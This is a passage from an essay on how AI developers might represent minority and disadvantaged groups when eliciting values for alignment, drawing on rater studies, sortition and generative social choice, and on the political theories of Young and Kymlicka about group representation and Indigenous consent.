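Participants in a study by Ali and colleagues rated responses about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, and disagreed on about 85% of them. The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in different ways, trained models on the results, and measured how far each model's toxicity fell. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the study's scale, about 53% more than the 0.158 reduction from a majority vote. Using only the responses on which all raters agreed reduced it by just 0.039, though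 that also meant discarding most of the data.

Plain averaging achieved 0.229, nearly as much as keeping everything, even though it doesn't record who disagreed. So the result is a good reason not to use majority votes, but it doesn't show that minorities need separate treatment. Lower toxicity also doesn't necessarily mean that a model reflects a minority's values. GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI model, scored the toxicity, and the researchers checked its scores against human experts' judgements, not each group's.

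The study gives more direct evidence that groups judge the same answers differently. After adjusting for other characteristics, the researchers found that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. These differences also affected the trained models. A model trained on White participants' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than one trained on the same number of ratings from Black participants. Nobody asked Black participants to judge the finished models, so the lower score doesn't show that their ratings produced a worse model by their own standards.

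The groups differed modestly, and people within each group disagreed widely. Agreement on toxicity ratings within each group ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A developer that learned the average view of Black participants would still know little about what any one of them thought.

### Choosing raters by lottery

Much of the data used in alignment comes from whoever was available to rate answers. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried to correct for this with sortition, the method of choosing citizens' assemblies by lottery. They started with 1,394 people who had rated chatbot answers for an existing dataset, PRISM, and drew a panel of 145 by lottery to match American adults on seven characteristics, including ethnicity, religion, age and education. The lottery also maximized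 the lowest chance any individual had of being picked.

The researchers trained one model on the panel's ratings alone, another on everyone's ratings, and a third on everyone's ratings with each person weighted by their chance of selection. GPT-5.2 then judged the models' answers to 3,000 questions against the 75 principles from *Collective Constitutional AI*. The panel's model beat the model trained on everyone's ratings in about 62% of comparisons, even though the panel supplied only a tenth of the data. The weighted model won 52% of the time.

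This is evidence that the mix of raters can matter more than their number. If a developer's raters are unrepresentative, carefully choosing a smaller group is better than adding more of the same people.

A good score against the constitution from *Collective Constitutional AI* doesn't show that the method helps minorities. A cross-section of Americans wrote that constitution, and *Collective Constitutional AI* dropped the statements on which its two groups disagreed. A model could therefore score perfectly while ignoring everything distinctive about a small group. A panel of 145 would include only about three members of a group that makes up 2% of the population. The quotas also covered each characteristic separately, so the panel could have the right number of Black members and the right number of Muslims without including any Black Muslims. People who answered "Other" had no quota, and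 surveys often put small faiths in that category.

Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, because the pool had too few suitable Americans. Someone who filled a place meant for an American minority might have lived in Britain and had quite different concerns. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values.

### Minority opinions in AI summaries

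Developers can now use a language model to summarize what people write in their own words. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests how well models do this. The researchers collected written opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five language models produced 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own view on one of the questions, then rated a summary of the opinions on that question, partly on how well it represented their own view. The resulting dataset is called DeliberationBank.

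The researchers used these ratings to train a program that predicts how well a person would feel a summary represented them, then used it to assess 18 language models. They found that the models systematically under-represented minority viewpoints. "Minority" here means people who hold a less common opinion on the question, who may or may not belong to a group that is outnumbered or has less power. The program's ratings had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's own, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is well above the 0.20 of the best general-purpose model in the same comparison, but the program can still be wrong about a particular summary.

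More participants would not solve this problem. If 20 of 1,000 comments raise an issue, a 500-word summary that gave every comment equal space would have ten words on it. If 200 of 10,000 comments raised it, the summary would still have only ten. In practice, whoever writes the summary will either leave the issue out or give it more than its share, and needs a rule for deciding which.

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) developed such a rule in *Generative Social Choice*. Their method produces a short list of statements, rather than one that everybody can accept, and guarantees places on it to groups that are large enough. If the list has five statements and any fifth of the participants would all be well served by the same statement, the method can't assign all of them to statements they like less. A language model writes the statements and predicts how much each participant would agree with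 them, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those predictions are.

In a trial of the method, 100 Americans gave their views on how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. The method produced five statements from these views, and 93 people in a new sample of 100 said that one of the statements captured their opinion "mostly" or "perfectly". Any group of people who agree with each other has a claim to representation under this method, so nobody has to decide in advance which minorities deserve recognition.

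But the guarantee only covers groups that make up at least one fifth of the participants, and a group of 2% would need a list of 50 statements to be guaranteed one. It is also easier to fit several groups' views into a list than into a single answer. If 50 statements about religious objects in schools included one from Sikhs, a developer would know what Sikhs wanted the chatbot to tell the worried parent, but would still have to decide whether the chatbot should say it.

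## The argument from structural disadvantage

A fair sample and a majority vote can leave any small group without influence, whether its members are Sikhs or beekeepers. Most people would think the Sikhs have the stronger complaint. Iris Marion Young's work offers a reason based on structural disadvantage, which is lasting disadvantage that institutions and habits produce together, whether or not anyone intends it. *Social Movements and the Politics of Difference* (Young 1990) is about democracies, mainly the United States, so applying it to AI extends the argument.

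Young argues for two reasons that a democracy should give oppressed groups, and only oppressed groups, their own representation. First, when some groups are privileged, procedures that treat everybody alike tend to reproduce the outlook of the privileged. Second, people in oppressed groups know things about how society works that others tend to miss.

### Groups and oppression

In Young's 1990 account, members of a social group have an affinity with each other because they share practices or a way of life, which also sets them apart from at least one other group. People who live downwind of the same smokestacks share an interest, and socialists share political beliefs, but she counts neither as a social group.

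Young later put less weight on shared features and more on people's relations to others. As Young explains in *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, the inhabitants of what is now New Zealand once saw themselves as dozens or hundreds of separate groups. They began to see themselves as Māori only after meeting the British, who differed from them more than those groups differed from one another.

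Disadvantage can also come from people's position in relation to others. Young borrows the philosopher Marilyn Frye's comparison to a birdcage, where no single wire keeps the bird in but all the wires together do. In American cities, for example, discrimination limits where many Black and Latino families can live. Owners let buildings in those neighbourhoods decay, investors stay away, and politicians focus more on richer areas. Children in the poorer neighbourhoods get a worse education and have fewer job prospects, even though hardly anyone set out to harm them.

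Young names five forms of oppression, any one of which is enough to make a group oppressed:

- exploitation, when one group's work systematically benefits another
- marginalisation, when society shuts people out of useful work and social life
- powerlessness, when people take orders and never have any authority themselves
- cultural imperialism, when a dominant group's experience passes for the norm
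- violence, when people have to fear attack because of the group they belong to.

A group can be oppressed without a matching group of oppressors, as Young notes in *Five Faces of Oppression* (2014). Cultural imperialism is the form of oppression most relevant to a chatbot's answers. For example, calling a kirpan just a knife may seem neutral to most people, because they don't notice that this is how it looks to someone who isn't Sikh.

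### Equal procedures, unequal voices

Young supports the first premise partly with an early study by Jane Mansbridge of a New England town that governed itself through open meetings. Women, Black people and working-class people took part less than white middle-class men, and their interests got less attention. These men were more used to speaking persuasively and assumed authority more readily, while mothers and old people found it harder to get to the meetings. Young also cites school systems in which greater democracy led to more segregation, because white people were more numerous, richer and more articulate.

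This evidence applies fairly well to a panel that discusses AI values, where confident speakers can also dominate. It applies less well to a survey, where nobody can talk over anyone else and every ranking counts equally. But Young also argues that privileged people's assumptions determine which issues come up, and this can happen in a survey too. When a company picks the prompts, participants can only rank answers to questions that its staff thought worth asking.

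Young infers that a democracy can counteract the bias only by giving a voice to the groups within it. "Only" seems too strong, since the town could have offered childcare, and whoever chaired the meeting could have called on people who hadn't spoken. Young doubts that such measures are enough, because everyone's social position shapes their view. A chair who has never heard of a kirpan won't think to ask about it, however fairly they share out the speaking time. This is a good reason to let outsiders help set the agenda, but it doesn't yet explain why they should come from oppressed groups.

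### Knowledge that depends on social position

The second premise is meant to fill that gap. Philosophers call a strong version of it the situated knowledge thesis. Toole (2019) writes in *From Standpoint Epistemology to Epistemic Oppression* that whether a person is in a position to know certain things depends partly on facts connected with their social identity. Young needs only the weaker claim that members of some groups are sometimes better placed to foresee a policy's effects. Sikh parents, for instance, may know what tends to happen to a child after another family complains about a kirpan. Other people could learn this, but they would have to know to ask about it.

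Members of a group also disagree, so it is unclear what its representative should represent. Young answers by distinguishing interests, opinions and perspectives in a chapter of *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), also published in Portuguese as *Representação política, identidade e minorias* (2006). People's interests are what they need to achieve their own ends, and their opinions are their principles and priorities about what should be done. A perspective is the set of experiences, questions and assumptions from which people in a similar social position start to reason. People who share a perspective can still come to opposite conclusions.

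One of Young's examples is the *Pittsburgh Courier*, an African American newspaper whose opinion pages ranged from far-right libertarianism to far-left socialism. Its choice of stories and the questions it asked about them still reflected a recognisably African American perspective. Another example is from 1992, when several women accused the US senator Robert Packwood of sexual harassment and many senators were reluctant to hold hearings. Women from both houses of Congress jointly demanded an investigation. They disagreed about politics and about whether Packwood was guilty, but agreed the accusations were serious enough to investigate.

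The political theorist Melissa Williams objects that perspectives and interests are not so easy to separate, because a shared perspective limits how people can interpret their interests. Young agrees that a perspective helps people work out their interests, but replies that people in similar positions often find that many of their interests differ.

The distinction matters for value elicitation because surveys and votes mostly collect opinions. On Young's later account, Sikhs could reasonably demand that someone raise the subject of the kirpan and explain how a complaint affects a child, but not that their preferred answer win. The argument therefore supports involving disadvantaged groups early, when a developer is choosing topics and prompts, more than it supports giving their votes extra weight at the end. It also favours having several representatives from each group. Young thinks a small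 committee of women would convey women's perspective better than one woman could, because it can include some of the differences among them.

Privileged people also have perspectives and know things that others don't, so if knowledge were all that mattered, a developer should hear from every group. Young limits the claim to oppressed groups because she thinks privileged groups already get a hearing. That may not be true of every exercise. An online survey, for example, might include hardly any rich people, but it would be odd to call the rich unheard if they run the company that commissioned it.

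### Money, answers and vetoes

Institutions would need to support the three powers that Young wants oppressed groups to have. Public money would help members organise and reach a considered view of their own situation. Decision-makers would have to show that they had taken the group's proposals into account. A group could veto only policies that affect it directly, such as policies on reproductive rights for women or on the use of reservation land for American Indians.

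Helping minorities organise would change what a developer learns from them. Most Sikhs have probably never discussed what a chatbot should say about a kirpan, so a survey would collect their first reactions. If a Sikh organisation had money to hold its own meetings before the developer consulted it, the developer could get a considered proposal and an account of where Sikhs disagree.

The argument does not depend on a group's share of the population. Young points out that proportional representation might give American Indians no seats in a legislature. Reserving half the seats for women might be more than they need to have their perspective heard, and could leave too few for other groups.

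The two premises are good reasons for funding and a duty to respond, but not for a veto. A person can know something important about a decision without having a right to block it. A veto requires the further claim that some decisions are properly the group's own, which is plausible for a woman's pregnancy or a tribe's land but less so for a rule about the kirpan, which concerns other parents too. Young accepts that vetoes may stall decisions, but replies that this is sometimes just if the alternative is to keep ignoring the same groups. A stalemate might protect a tribe by preventing anyone from building on its land, but it would not protect Sikhs, because the chatbot would keep answering questions while the rule was undecided.

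By 2000, Young also had doubts about reserved seats in elected legislatures and recommended them only as a temporary last resort. Such seats can fix a group's identity in place, and their holders may lose touch with the people they represent. Young thought they caused fewer problems on temporary commissions with a limited task, which is closer to what an AI developer would set up. Even there, members are political representatives only if they answer to an organised constituency. A developer that reserved two seats for Sikhs without helping Sikhs to organise would not meet this condition. The Loop's *Inclusive democracy* accepts Young's justification for group representation but argues that the designs of the 1990s, including quotas and reserved seats, need serious updating.

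### Voice, trust and memory

Williams makes a narrower case about legislatures in *Voice, Trust, and Memory* (1998). The argument from voice, which resembles Young's, is that legislators need to hear a marginalised group's perspective from people who can explain it and respond to objections. The argument from trust is that people have good reason not to rely on members of a more powerful group to represent them when that group has repeatedly let them down. Memory helps to identify the groups to which these arguments apply. They share a memory of discrimination that the state carried out or supported, and they remain unequal today.

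Trust could justify representation even when a developer already understands a minority well. Suppose a developer's staff studied Sikhism thoroughly and wrote an excellent rule about the kirpan. Sikhs might still doubt that the company would keep the rule when it became inconvenient. It would help if people they trusted had taken part in writing the rule and could check that the company followed it. Young adds that groups with a history of exclusion may give up on politics, and that representation can bring them back.

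This argument is harder to apply to AI companies, because Williams mostly has in mind a history of mistreatment by states. Few groups have dealt with any AI developer long enough to build up such grievances. A group would have to show either that the developer itself has given it reason for distrust, or that its experience with governments and other powerful institutions is a fair guide to how the developer will behave.

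### Which groups qualify

In 1990, Young's test for whether a group should have special representation was whether it suffered any of the five forms of oppression. Her later test was whether the group's perspective would probably be left out of discussion without special measures. A group's perspective could be left out because the group is relatively small, because it is socially or economically disadvantaged, or because other perspectives dominate public debate. Williams requires both past discrimination and present inequality.

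Women meet all three tests in many countries, although they are not outnumbered. A fair sample for an AI survey would already be about half women, so they don't need oversampling to be counted accurately. Their claim is mainly to a say in what the survey asks about. Women could make up half the participants and still never rank an answer about harassment, just as women's votes in American elections did not ensure that the Senate would take the accusations against Packwood seriously.

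A small but rich religious group is harder to place. Wealth doesn't rule it out under Young's earlier test, because rich people can still face violence, and others can still treat their practices as strange. If its neighbours respect it and leave it alone, the group fails that test but may pass her later one, because it is small enough to be overlooked. On Williams's test, it would need a history of official discrimination and some continuing inequality. Even if it qualifies, it hardly needs money to organise, though it may need the developer to answer its proposals. It also can't demand a platform just to express its culture, because Young did not consider that sufficient grounds for special representation.

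An unpopular political minority usually fails every test. Its members share opinions, and Young points out that opinions, unlike perspectives, can be illegitimate in themselves. A society does not owe white supremacists help in spreading their views, even if they are few and widely disliked. The general rule is that people are free to express their opinions and to organise, though Young would support legitimate groups that lack resources.

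Some of the technical methods for protecting minorities therefore protect groups defined by shared opinions, to which Young gives no special claim. The software used in *Collective Constitutional AI* grouped people by their votes, and max-min training groups raters by their preferences. Caputo complains that the constitution left out Group B's values, but Young's argument supports this complaint only if Group B's members were also disadvantaged, which the researchers did not examine. Both methods would also miss a disadvantaged group whose members differ in their votes or preferences.

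Young's distinction between perspective and opinion is harder to apply to religious groups, however. A Sikh's account of wearing a kirpan to school conveys a perspective, but the belief that Sikhs ought to wear one is an opinion. A chatbot can hardly explain the practice without mentioning the belief. A developer could ask Sikhs to describe both accurately without committing its model to the belief.

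A group may also be disadvantaged in only one country. Sikhs, for example, are a small minority in Britain but a majority in the Indian state of Punjab. Young's relational account suits such cases because it ties a group's position to the society its members live in. *Rethinking Descriptive Representation* (Kamgain Mafoko, 2025) uses Young's framework this way to argue for guaranteed representation of LGBTQ+ people in Canada's parliaments. The argument relies on Canada's institutions and its history of state discrimination, so applying it to another country would require new evidence.

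A chatbot's developer may use the same rules in every country. If a religious group is oppressed in one country and dominant in another, giving it influence over those rules could also help it where it already has power. It would make more sense to limit the group's special say to answers that affect people where it is disadvantaged. The developer would then need rules that vary by place, or general rules that require the model to consider local circumstances.

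### Whether the claims would ever end

If disadvantage entitles a group to representation, many groups could claim it. For example, Tozer (2018), in *Is there a sound democratic case for raising the membership of young people…*, asks whether parties and unions should use descriptive representation to bring in more young people, and describes their under-representation as a concern for democracy. Young replies that the fear of endless claims should disappear once people remember that only oppressed groups qualify.

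That reply is too quick. Young suggests that a city's school committee could represent Black people, Hispanic people, women, gay men and lesbians, poor and working-class people, disabled people and students. Those seven groups probably include most of the city's residents. Young also wants oppressed people to have representation within each group, so women would be represented in a Black caucus and Black people in a women's caucus. Seven groups can overlap in 21 pairs, not counting overlaps among three groups.

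Williams's stricter test would shorten the list, but it could exclude people whose disadvantage is recent or has little to do with the state. Another solution is to limit what each group can claim. Any disadvantaged group could submit proposals, but the developer would owe it a reply only on rules that affect it in particular. Replies take staff time, but their number isn't fixed like the number of seats on a twelve-person panel.

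Vetoes are much harder to give to many groups. If each of 20 groups had an independent 5% chance of blocking any rule, only about 36% of rules would pass (0.95^20). Restricting each group's veto to rules that directly affect it would help, but groups would have an incentive to interpret "directly" broadly.

Critics also fear that the groups would compete for favours. Young reports a complaint by the political theorist Jean Elshtain that the movements of such groups turn politics into a clamour of self-interested demands. Young replies that their main demands are for equality and inclusion, which they present to everyone as matters of justice. Having to justify demands to people in different positions should also discourage purely selfish ones. This reply works better for a mixed panel than for separate forums such as STELA's, where participants never had to defend a rule to the other groups.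 A developer that uses separate forums could bring representatives from each together afterwards.

Someone still has to decide which groups qualify, and oppressed groups may have no voice in that decision either. Young calls this a paradox that no philosophical argument can resolve. In practice, a public names some groups and the rest have to petition to be included. In a democracy, a group that fails to persuade officials can campaign to replace them, but it has no such power over a company's staff.

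### From laws to AI models

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, extend Young's theory to AI. They look for a reason to give people a say in AI development that would hold even if experts could build equally good systems without asking anyone.

Wielinga and Buijsman start with research on what makes people see a procedure as fair. People tend to care about having a chance to speak and about whether decision-makers take their needs seriously, even when the result goes against them. In one experiment on an algorithm that divided goods among members of a group, explaining its rules did not make it seem fairer, but letting members discuss and change the result did, although 80% of groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that participants may have discovered that the algorithm's division was already the best one. Feeling that a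 process is fair is also weak evidence that it is, because a company could make people feel heard without changing anything.

Their main argument avoids this problem by relying on Young's idea of domination. People are dominated when others can determine the conditions under which they act and they have no comparable power over those others. Wielinga and Buijsman argue that many AI systems shape those conditions. Search engines and social media feeds influence what millions of people know, and governments use algorithms to look for benefit fraud and predict crime. If the people affected have no say in how such systems work, they are dominated even when the systems treat them well.

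Wielinga and Buijsman use Young's five forms of oppression to identify the groups that most need representation, and they want decision-makers to give those groups' views due weight. Giving everyone a vote would not be enough, because a majority could still ignore oppressed groups. Wielinga and Buijsman also warn that consultation can exploit the people consulted. In their view, representation is still needed under laws such as the European Union's AI Act, because these laws leave developers many choices that affect people's lives.

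The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects that AI never has such a pervasive effect by itself, because it always works within an institution that already has power. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that social media networks and search engines could not exist in anything like their present form without their algorithms. This is a good answer for those companies, but when a government agency uses an algorithm to investigate benefit claims, the agency has the legal power, and the people affected have at least as strong a claim against the agency as against the developer.

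A chatbot's advice is less like a law than either of these. Nobody has to follow it, and a user who dislikes it can ask another chatbot. Wielinga and Buijsman assume that influence can count as domination without being total control, but they leave open how much is enough. If any influence were enough, newspapers and novelists would dominate their readers, and few people think that minorities should have a veto over novels.

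Social practices, like laws, set the conditions in which people act, and Haslanger (2023) observes in *Situated Knowledge and Situated Values* that they govern most of our daily lives. Whether a Sikh child can wear a kirpan comfortably at school depends on both the school's rules and how other families react. If a popular chatbot gives thousands of worried parents the same advice, it could change those reactions in many schools at once. A newspaper article could too, but its readers can publicly dispute it, while each parent's conversation with the chatbot is private. The Sikh child also can't escape the effects by switching to another chatbot, because the advice goes to other parents.

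How far a model's behaviour resembles a law therefore depends on how people use the model. If a school used it to decide which reports of weapons to investigate, its treatment of the kirpan would carry some of the school's authority. Sikhs would then have a much stronger claim to help set the rule than they do when the model only gives ordinary advice. For ordinary advice, the case for giving a group a say is strongest when many people rely on the same model and its answers affect people who aren't using it. That case is a better argument for a duty to hear the group and respond than for a veto.

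Domination is a problem for the majority too. If a developer can set its model's values without answering to anyone, the majority has no control over those values either.

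## The argument from culture and self-government

The case from disadvantage would no longer apply if the disadvantage ended. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka thinks some minorities would still have a claim to special rights if society stopped oppressing them, because they would still be trying to maintain their own culture among institutions built around another. His theory is about states, especially Canada, so applying it to AI developers extends it.

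### Culture as a context of choice

Kymlicka starts with individuals, who need to be able to choose their aims, and revise mistaken ones, to lead a good life. A person can consider becoming a midwife, a monk or a hockey player only because the people around them have a name for that life and some idea of what makes it worthwhile. This is why Kymlicka calls a culture a "context of choice". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010), Kymlicka also values cultures because people's self-respect depends partly on the respect that others show their culture.

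The philosopher Charles Taylor values a culture's survival for its own sake, and would let Quebec try to ensure that future generations speak French. Kymlicka values a culture only for what it does for its members, who may change it as much as they like. In the 1960s, Quebec transformed its schools, politics and religious life. On Kymlicka's account, its culture survived, because the community that made these changes continued to exist.

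Kymlicka is concerned with "societal cultures", which have their own institutions in all areas of life, including education, work, worship and leisure, and usually a shared language and territory. The Québécois have one, and so do many Indigenous peoples. An immigrant community usually doesn't, because its members work and study in the institutions of the society they joined.

Schools teach in the majority's language and offices close on its holidays. Members of a minority may have to pay for their own schools or give up their language to find work. The state can't stay out of this, because it has to conduct its business in some language. Nobody chooses the culture they are born into. Kymlicka believes that a society should share the burden of disadvantages people did not choose, so the majority owes minorities some help, which may include rights that other citizens don't have.

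Equal individual rights would not be enough, because a state can take away a minority's power without violating any of them. Kymlicka (2019) gives the examples of settlement policy, the boundaries and powers of regional governments, and language policy. If 100,000 settlers move to the homeland of a minority of 50,000, everyone still has one vote, but the minority goes from having all the votes there to having a third.

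*Epistemic Subordination* (2026) extends the theory to generative AI. Cultural rights allow minorities to run institutions according to their own traditions, and the paper argues that generative AI enters those institutions in a way that earlier technologies did not. A people might control its own schools, for example, while its teachers plan lessons with a chatbot that explains history from another society's point of view. The schools could forbid this, but their teachers would then lose a tool that teachers elsewhere can use without giving anything up. Kymlicka is concerned with this kind of unequal burden, which can arise even if nobody has oppressed the minority.

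### Two reasons for special representation

In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Kymlicka distinguished three kinds of group rights. Self-government rights transfer power over certain matters to a people, as when an Indigenous council runs the schools on a reserve. Polyethnic rights, such as the helmet exemption for Sikhs, help immigrants and religious minorities join the wider society without giving up their customs. Special representation rights guarantee places for a group in shared institutions. Kymlicka (2017) explains that Canada accommodates immigrants through multicultural citizenship, Quebec through bilingual federalism, and Indigenous peoples through self-government and treaties.

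Kymlicka (1993), in *Group Representation in Canadian Politics*, separates two reasons a group can claim guaranteed places. One is systemic disadvantage, when barriers in the political process keep a group's views from being represented effectively. This is Young's reason, and Kymlicka treats places guaranteed on this basis as a form of political affirmative action. They should be temporary, because society should also be removing the barriers. Kymlicka adds that disadvantage is hard to measure, and that Young's list of oppressed groups in the United States seems to include 80% of the population.

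The other reason for guaranteed places is self-government. The Québécois and Canada's Indigenous peoples see themselves as nations that existed before the Canadian state and kept some of their powers when they became part of it. A right based on self-government has no end date, since it isn't a remedy for a wrong that society hopes to eliminate. A self-governing people needs guaranteed places on any body that can interpret or change its powers, such as the Supreme Court, though not on every body. On other matters, it may be entitled to less influence than before. If Quebec ran its own immigration system, for example, it would be unfair for Quebec's members of parliament to cast the deciding votes on an immigration law for the rest of Canada.

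The legal scholar Beverley Baines argued that women should have guaranteed seats in Canada's House of Commons because they have the same right to self-government as Indigenous peoples. Kymlicka replies that self-government is a right against the federal government's authority, so it does not entitle anyone to a larger share of that authority. Women, he says, would have to base their claim on disadvantage. An Indigenous people may have both claims at once, but it matters which one it makes, because the two apply to different bodies and for different lengths of time.

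### Three groups and one chatbot

Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people three questions. Should a chatbot retell an Indigenous people's sacred story if that people's law allows only initiated members to hear it? How should it answer the parent worried about a kirpan? Should it remove features of African American English when it polishes a job application?

Most of the 1,000 might say that the chatbot should retell the story, because they think information should be free. On the self-government view, the developer has asked the wrong people, and oversampling would not fix that. Spitzer (2018) makes a similar point about Canadian courts in *Reconciling Shared Rule*. In the only case under Canada's Charter of Rights to test guaranteed Indigenous representation, the court in effect put the voting rights of Canadians at large first. Spitzer argues that courts should first settle which people is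 entitled to decide, and that equal votes matter once that is clear. Similarly, a developer who counts 1,000 survey answers equally is assuming that those 1,000 people are the right ones to decide.

The people's authority over its story is strong, but it gives the people no extra say in how the chatbot discusses abortion or taxes. As with a veto, someone has to decide which questions the authority covers, and by Kymlicka's reasoning about the Supreme Court, the people should have guaranteed places on any panel that decides this. The idea that self-government reduces a people's influence elsewhere would seldom apply. Quebec would lose votes only on laws that did not affect Quebec, and a chatbot's general rules affect Indigenous users as much as anyone else.

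Most Sikhs in Canada are immigrants or their descendants, so they would have polyethnic rights. These rights give them a claim to a fair rule about the kirpan, but not necessarily to a part in writing it. To claim guaranteed places among those who write it, they would also have to show that barriers keep their views out. Their claim to a fair rule would remain even if those barriers were gone, because initiated Sikhs would still wear kirpans in a society without prejudice. In *Solidarities*, Kymlicka ties the traditional case for multicultural education to permanent settlement, which makes immigrants members of the people that the state serves. Tourists and seasonal workers don't necessarily qualify. A developer has little reason to copy that limit, since a chatbot has no citizens. Its advice about the kirpan affects a seasonal worker's child as much as a citizen's child.

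Most Black Americans do not seek to govern themselves as a separate nation, so their claim to special representation rests on disadvantage. That claim should end when the disadvantage does, but until then it covers far more subjects than an Indigenous people's claim to its stories. The barriers that keep Black people's views out of a survey about job applications could also keep them out of one about policing or medicine. A developer could review the special representation with each new model and end it once the ordinary process reliably included the group's views.

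| | Main ground | What the group could claim | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous people with a sacred story | Self-government | Authority over the story, and places on any panel that decides what this covers | Permanently |
| Immigrant community | Fair terms of integration | A rule that accommodates its practice, and places only if it is also disadvantaged | As long as the practice lasts |
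| Racial minority | Systemic disadvantage | Places wherever its views would otherwise be missed | Until the disadvantage ends |

These claims can also conflict. Kymlicka observes that disadvantaged groups generally want to be included in the larger society, while self-governing peoples want to loosen their ties to it. Black job applicants may want the common chatbot to serve them better, but an Indigenous people may want its story removed from the chatbot altogether. More seats on a shared panel would help the job applicants much more than the Indigenous people.

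Real groups do not fit the table perfectly. *Why Group Membership Matters* warns against defending group rights on grounds of disadvantage alone, because this implies that a group's identity is a handicap that an ideal society would do without. The paper suggests that this implication may be acceptable for race but not for indigeneity, ethnicity or religion, where shared practices give meaning to people's lives. Yet many speakers of African American English value it, so they could want a chatbot to respect it even if speaking it no longer lost anyone a job. That claim does not obviously fit any of Kymlicka's three kinds of right.

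### Free, prior and informed consent

The Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (United Nations, 2007) is the best-known international statement of claims to self-government. Although 143 countries voted for it, it is not a binding treaty. It recognises Indigenous peoples' right to self-determination, which includes autonomy in their internal and local affairs. Peoples who govern themselves keep the right to take part in the wider life of the state if they choose.

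Indigenous peoples may also participate in decisions that would affect their rights, through representatives they choose by their own procedures. If a developer recruited ten members of a people for a survey, those ten would not be such representatives, so their answers could not count as the people's permission to retell the story.

States must consult a people's institutions in good faith "in order to obtain their free, prior and informed consent" before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect that people. The Declaration does not define this phrase, but the words imply that a people should be able to refuse without pressure, before anyone has acted, and knowing what it would be agreeing to.

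The Declaration's consent requirement is stricter in some articles than in others. A state may not relocate a people, or store hazardous materials on its land, without consent. For laws, and for projects that affect a people's land or resources, the state must seek consent, but the text leaves room for dispute about what happens if the people refuses. The Declaration also allows limits on its rights when strictly necessary to protect the rights of others. It therefore supports something close to a veto in a few cases and a serious duty to negotiate in the rest.

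The Declaration also says that Indigenous peoples have the right to control their traditional knowledge and oral traditions, and that states must provide redress for cultural or spiritual property taken without their consent or in violation of their laws. Redress matters when it is too late to ask for prior consent, for example if a model learned the sacred story years ago from an anthropologist's book. The developer could still stop the model from retelling the story, keep the story out of future training data, or offer compensation. The Declaration calls for states to develop redress together with the peoples concerned, so the developer should not decide alone what is enough.

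Training a chatbot is neither a law nor an administrative measure, and the Declaration mainly addresses states. But a UN Human Rights Council document says that consent also applies to other state and industry activities that affect Indigenous peoples' rights to land and culture. Training a commercial model on sacred knowledge seems to be such an activity.

### What Indigenous people ask of AI

The Chadian activist Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, a former chair of the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, wants governments to treat Indigenous peoples as rights holders and decision-makers, and to make them formal participants in governing AI. Obara (2026) reports this in an interview with her, *Chadian environmental activist Hindou Oumarou*, and notes that data protection law usually concerns individuals, while communities often hold knowledge collectively. If one singer uploads a ceremonial song,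 such a law might treat the singer's permission as sufficient, even though the song belongs to the whole community.

Peter-Lucas Jones, head of the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, says that Indigenous communities must keep control of their digital data. *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Language Preservation* (2025) cites Jones's view and warns that publishing language materials without a community's consent can backfire. Collecting more data is the usual remedy when AI systems represent a group badly, but the group may prefer a chatbot that has less information about it.

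Two studies of education in Hawaiʻi raise the question of who judges a model's answers. *I Would Never Trust Anything Western* (2025) calls for developers to create AI together with Indigenous communities and to respect those communities' own decision-making structures. Language models make mistakes in Hawaiian, such as leaving out the ʻokina, a mark that stands for a consonant. Someone who knows the language can easily spot that omission, but *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) cites research showing that auditors without the relevant experience often miss harms and that standard tests may ignore what a community itself means by bias. The community would then need a say in designing the tests as well as in writing the rules.

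Some want models that follow their own people's norms. Lars Ailo Bongo, who leads the Sámi AI Lab in Norway, hopes AI will make it easier to build models "aligned to Sámi views and norms", according to Grist's *AI is a double-edged sword for Indigenous land protection, UN experts warn*. In the same article, Ibrahim says AI could help Indigenous peoples protect their land if it is used "on our terms".

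Much of what Indigenous leaders ask for has little to do with a chatbot's answers. Grist's *Indigenous land defenders are being killed, AI is scraping their knowledge* describes how, at the Permanent Forum in April 2026, they objected to AI systems that scrape traditional knowledge without consent and also talked about violence against people who defend their land. Maren Storslett, a member of the Sámi Parliament in Norway, told another UN meeting that large data centres already put pressure on Sámi territory, and that the Sámi "need to be at the table". Grist's *Data centers are booming. Indigenous leaders want help protecting their lands* reports that some communities welcome such projects for their economic benefits. A developer that consults a people only about the wording of a model constitution leaves out the model's use of water and electricity, which may matter more to them.

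Other Indigenous people may not want a seat. Spitzer reports that some in Canada have hesitated to accept guaranteed seats because they do not want to adopt alien institutions or legitimise colonial rule. The political theorist Glen Coulthard argues that when a state grants recognition to Indigenous peoples, it keeps the power to set the terms and does not need their recognition in return. Most AI developers are in a similar position, since they can offer a people two seats on a panel and withdraw them later without depending on that people for anything. Defenders of recognition reply that a people can affirm its own worth and still accept help from the state, and that refusing it could leave poor communities with even less support. That seems right about money and services, but it is a weaker reason to accept a seat on a panel the developer can ignore.

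### Whether people need a culture of their own

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron rejects Kymlicka's starting point, writing in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* that communities "do not come ready-packaged". Trade, empire and migration have mixed cultures for centuries, so a state that tries to protect one culture may favour a supposedly pure version of it and make it harder for the culture's members to adapt.

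Waldron also denies that people need any particular culture in order to choose how to live. They need cultural materials, but these can come from anywhere. Americans have drawn on the Bible, Roman mythology and the Grimms' fairy tales, which never belonged to a single culture. *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* goes further, arguing that people can fully evaluate their own values only by comparing them with those of other cultures.

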